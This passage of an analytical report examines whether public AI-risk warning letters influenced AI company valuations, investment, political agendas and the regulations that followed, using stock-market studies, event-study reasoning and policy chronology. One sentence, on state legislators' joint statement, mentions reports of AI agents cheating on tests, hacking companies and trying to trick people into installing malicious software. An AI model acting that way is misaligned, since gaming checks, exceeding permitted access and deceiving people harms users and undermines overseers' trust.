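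When the results appear, they will probably reveal only large differences. With about 106 people per source, two sources would have to differ by almost 0.4 standard deviations for the study to have a good chance of detecting it. The study also used posts rather than open letters, and an American audience that has read about Anthropic's IPO may be more suspicious of a lab than a Chinese audience would be.

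### Valuations and investment

No published study appears to isolate the effect of an AI warning letter on a company's value, funding or sales. The timing is some evidence that the letters didn't start the investment boom. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, two months before the pause letter. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development that followed made more people worry. If so, warnings and valuations would rise together even if neither affected the other. The letters could still have added to a boom already under way.

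Campos-Martins (2024), in *Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices*, looked for days when the shares of 15 US companies involved in AI all moved unusually. The method estimates how much each share would normally move on a given day, flags days when many moved much more, and removes shocks that also hit the rest of the economy. None of the 20 largest AI-specific shocks between March 2004 and March 2024 happened in 2023, the year of the pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk.

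This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the method could easily miss a letter. The same list leaves out the release of ChatGPT and the day in May 2023 when Nvidia's shares rose by almost a quarter. In the model, Nvidia's shares hardly respond to AI-specific shocks, and Tesla's don't respond at all.

The paper also shows how tempting it is to match market moves to events afterwards. One label on its chart of the companies' shared volatility reads "open letter warning of military AI", presumably referring to the July 2015 letter against autonomous weapons. But the large shock that month came on 17 July, 11 days before that letter, when Google's shares jumped after its quarterly results.

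Investors do react to new products. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that shares more sensitive to AI did especially well around major model releases.

Investors may also care about regulation. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 by type of AI risk, then tested whether investors earned more by holding shares that tend to rise with each type of news. They did so only for the type Shen labels misinformation. The shares most sensitive to this news returned about half a percentage point a month more than the least sensitive, after adjusting for standard risk factors. Despite the label, this type of news peaked mostly because of policy, such as the EU's AI Act, US executive orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen argues that these shares do well when AI policy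 becomes clearer and badly when it is uncertain, so investors want extra return for holding them.

Shen got no usable series for the category of AI system failures, where a warning about losing control would belong. So if letters affect share prices, it may be less by making AI sound powerful than by changing what investors expect governments to do. That would fit the capture account better than the hype account. But Shen studied news in general, and letters are a very small part of it.

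Large valuations and grave warnings can coexist. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a value above $2 trillion while warning of existential risk. Around the same time, Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay its own IPO until it could "make confident safety decisions", and the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion privately at a value of about $1.4 trillion. The warnings evidently didn't drive investors away. To know whether they attracted any, we would have to know what the same investors would have paid without them.

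### How to measure the effect of a letter

Economists usually measure an announcement's effect on markets with an event study, which compares prices shortly before and after it. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) applies this method to US government bonds around the release of 47 AI models. Long-term interest rates fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. Björkegren cautions that there is little data and that the result assumes release dates are unrelated to anything else that moves interest rates.

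That assumption would be much harder to defend for letters, because people write them in response to events. Björkegren's main analysis covers 15 trading days on each side of a release. For *Pacing the Frontier*, that window would include OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in and the open-weights letter. OpenAI and Anthropic also had no daily share price to study at the time.

There are also too few letters to detect a small effect on share prices. Suppose a letter raises an AI company's share price by 0.5%, and the price moves by about 2% on an ordinary day for other reasons (both figures are invented). A researcher would need about (2.8 × 2 / 0.5)² ≈ 125 letters to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Measuring over a single trading hour would reduce the noise to about 0.8% and the number of letters needed to about 20, but there have been only about a dozen prominent ones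 since 2023.

A randomised experiment would be more practical. Researchers could give professional investors a description of an invented AI start-up and ask how much they would invest and at what valuation. One group would read that the founder had signed a warning about extinction, and another would read nothing about letters. A third would read that the founder had signed a letter about something unrelated, to separate the effect of the warning from that of being well known. Repeating the experiment with job applicants and corporate customers would also test the reputation account. The experiment would miss any effect a real letter has on overall market sentiment, but it would show whether investors treat a warning as a selling point.

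### After the pause letter

The pause letter did not lead to a pause. A year later, the Future of Life Institute itself pointed to the companies' "vast investments in infrastructure to train ever-more giant AI systems". GPT-5 did not come out until August 2025, but the letter can't be credited with the long wait, because Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training the model and wouldn't be for some time.

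The letters of 2023 more visibly changed what politicians talked about. The clearest case is a speech that September by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. She repeated the words of the Statement on AI Risk, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit critical of the industry, adds that earlier official documents, such as those from the US in 2016 and the Commission in 2021, did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI.

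The senior official's use of the statement's text is good evidence that it reached her office, and some evidence for the agenda-setting version of the distraction account. It doesn't show that the statement changed European law, because the Commission had proposed the AI Act two years earlier and ChatGPT had since alarmed many people who never read a letter.

The link to other events is looser. Altman testified to the US Senate in May 2023, and the British government held its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November. *Big bang, low bar* notes that existential risk had been discussed in the White House and 10 Downing Street before the summit. The letters probably helped make the subject respectable, which the Center for AI Safety had said was its aim. But lab heads were also meeting politicians in person, and the order of events doesn't show whether the letters or the meetings mattered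 more.

### After Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared when the US government was already alarmed. Axios traces the administration's role as gatekeeper to April 2026, when Anthropic revealed how well its Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws. The restrictions on new models came before the letter, so it can't have caused them.

The day after the letter came out, Altman told reporters at the Capitol that he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow AI development. This makes the letter's influence harder to measure. If the government had later granted the letter's request, the cause might have been the signatures of more than 1,200 employees or a private conversation with one chief executive.

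Some state legislators in New York, Illinois and California did take up the idea. In September they asked the labs to negotiate a pacing framework, writing in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) that coordinated efforts "to pace the frontier of AI development" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The wording is so close to the letter's title that they very likely knew of the letter. But they did not mention it, and the reasons they gave were reports of AI agents cheating on tests, hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software.

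The federal response was much cooler. Axios reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause," because China wouldn't. Bessent gave competition as the reason not to slow down, whereas the signatories had given it as the reason to build international tools for doing so.

Three weeks later, on 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary, and President Trump called the accord "morally binding". The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that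 the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The accord may not be a result of the letter, although it came two months later and involved many of the same companies. Basu describes it as Washington's response to a run of AI safety failures, and sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Its outside evaluation could be useful for a slowdown one day, but the accord otherwise has little in common with the letter's request for international tools to control the pace of development. Dario Amodei, who signed both, called the accord only "a start".

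The companies have since had to accept some deadlines. On 3 December, the White House said they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

### Who bears the rules

If the letters were part of a plan to burden smaller competitors, we would expect the rules that followed to apply to those competitors. The table lists four sets of rules adopted since 2023, whether or not a letter influenced them.

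| Rules | Where the main burden starts | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| President Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Reports to the government on training runs above 10²⁶ operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, extra duties for the most capable models | Training runs above 10²⁵ operations, with some exceptions | Law |
| California's SB 53 | Heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Law |
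| White House accord | Six named companies | Voluntary |

All four put most of the burden on large developers. This fits poorly with the accusation that the labs used fear to get rules against start-ups, although they may have tried and failed.

The European threshold comes closest to covering smaller companies. If a modern chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. A well-funded start-up can afford that, and the cost will fall as chips improve. A limit based on revenue, like California's, doesn't become stricter as computing gets cheaper. The open models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B each used at most about half of 10²⁵ operations, so the European threshold alone would not cover them, but it might cover their successors. The AI Act's lighter duties, such as documentation,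 start well below this threshold.

The accord places no burden on small developers, because they didn't sign it. Its six signatories probably benefited by avoiding stricter rules, at least for now. Audits are the best example. New York legislator Alex Bores, quoted by Axios, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Later that month, OpenAI signed an accord that calls for outside evaluators but has no legal force. One would expect this from a company that wanted the reputation for being audited without the obligation, though a company might also sincerely prefer one national arrangement to a different law in every state.

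The standards due in January could still hurt small companies. If the government or large customers later expect every developer to meet them, start-ups will have to raise money for safety teams and auditors that the six signatories will already have paid for. A revenue exemption would prevent most of this harm, so whether the big labs ask for one will be a useful test of their motives.
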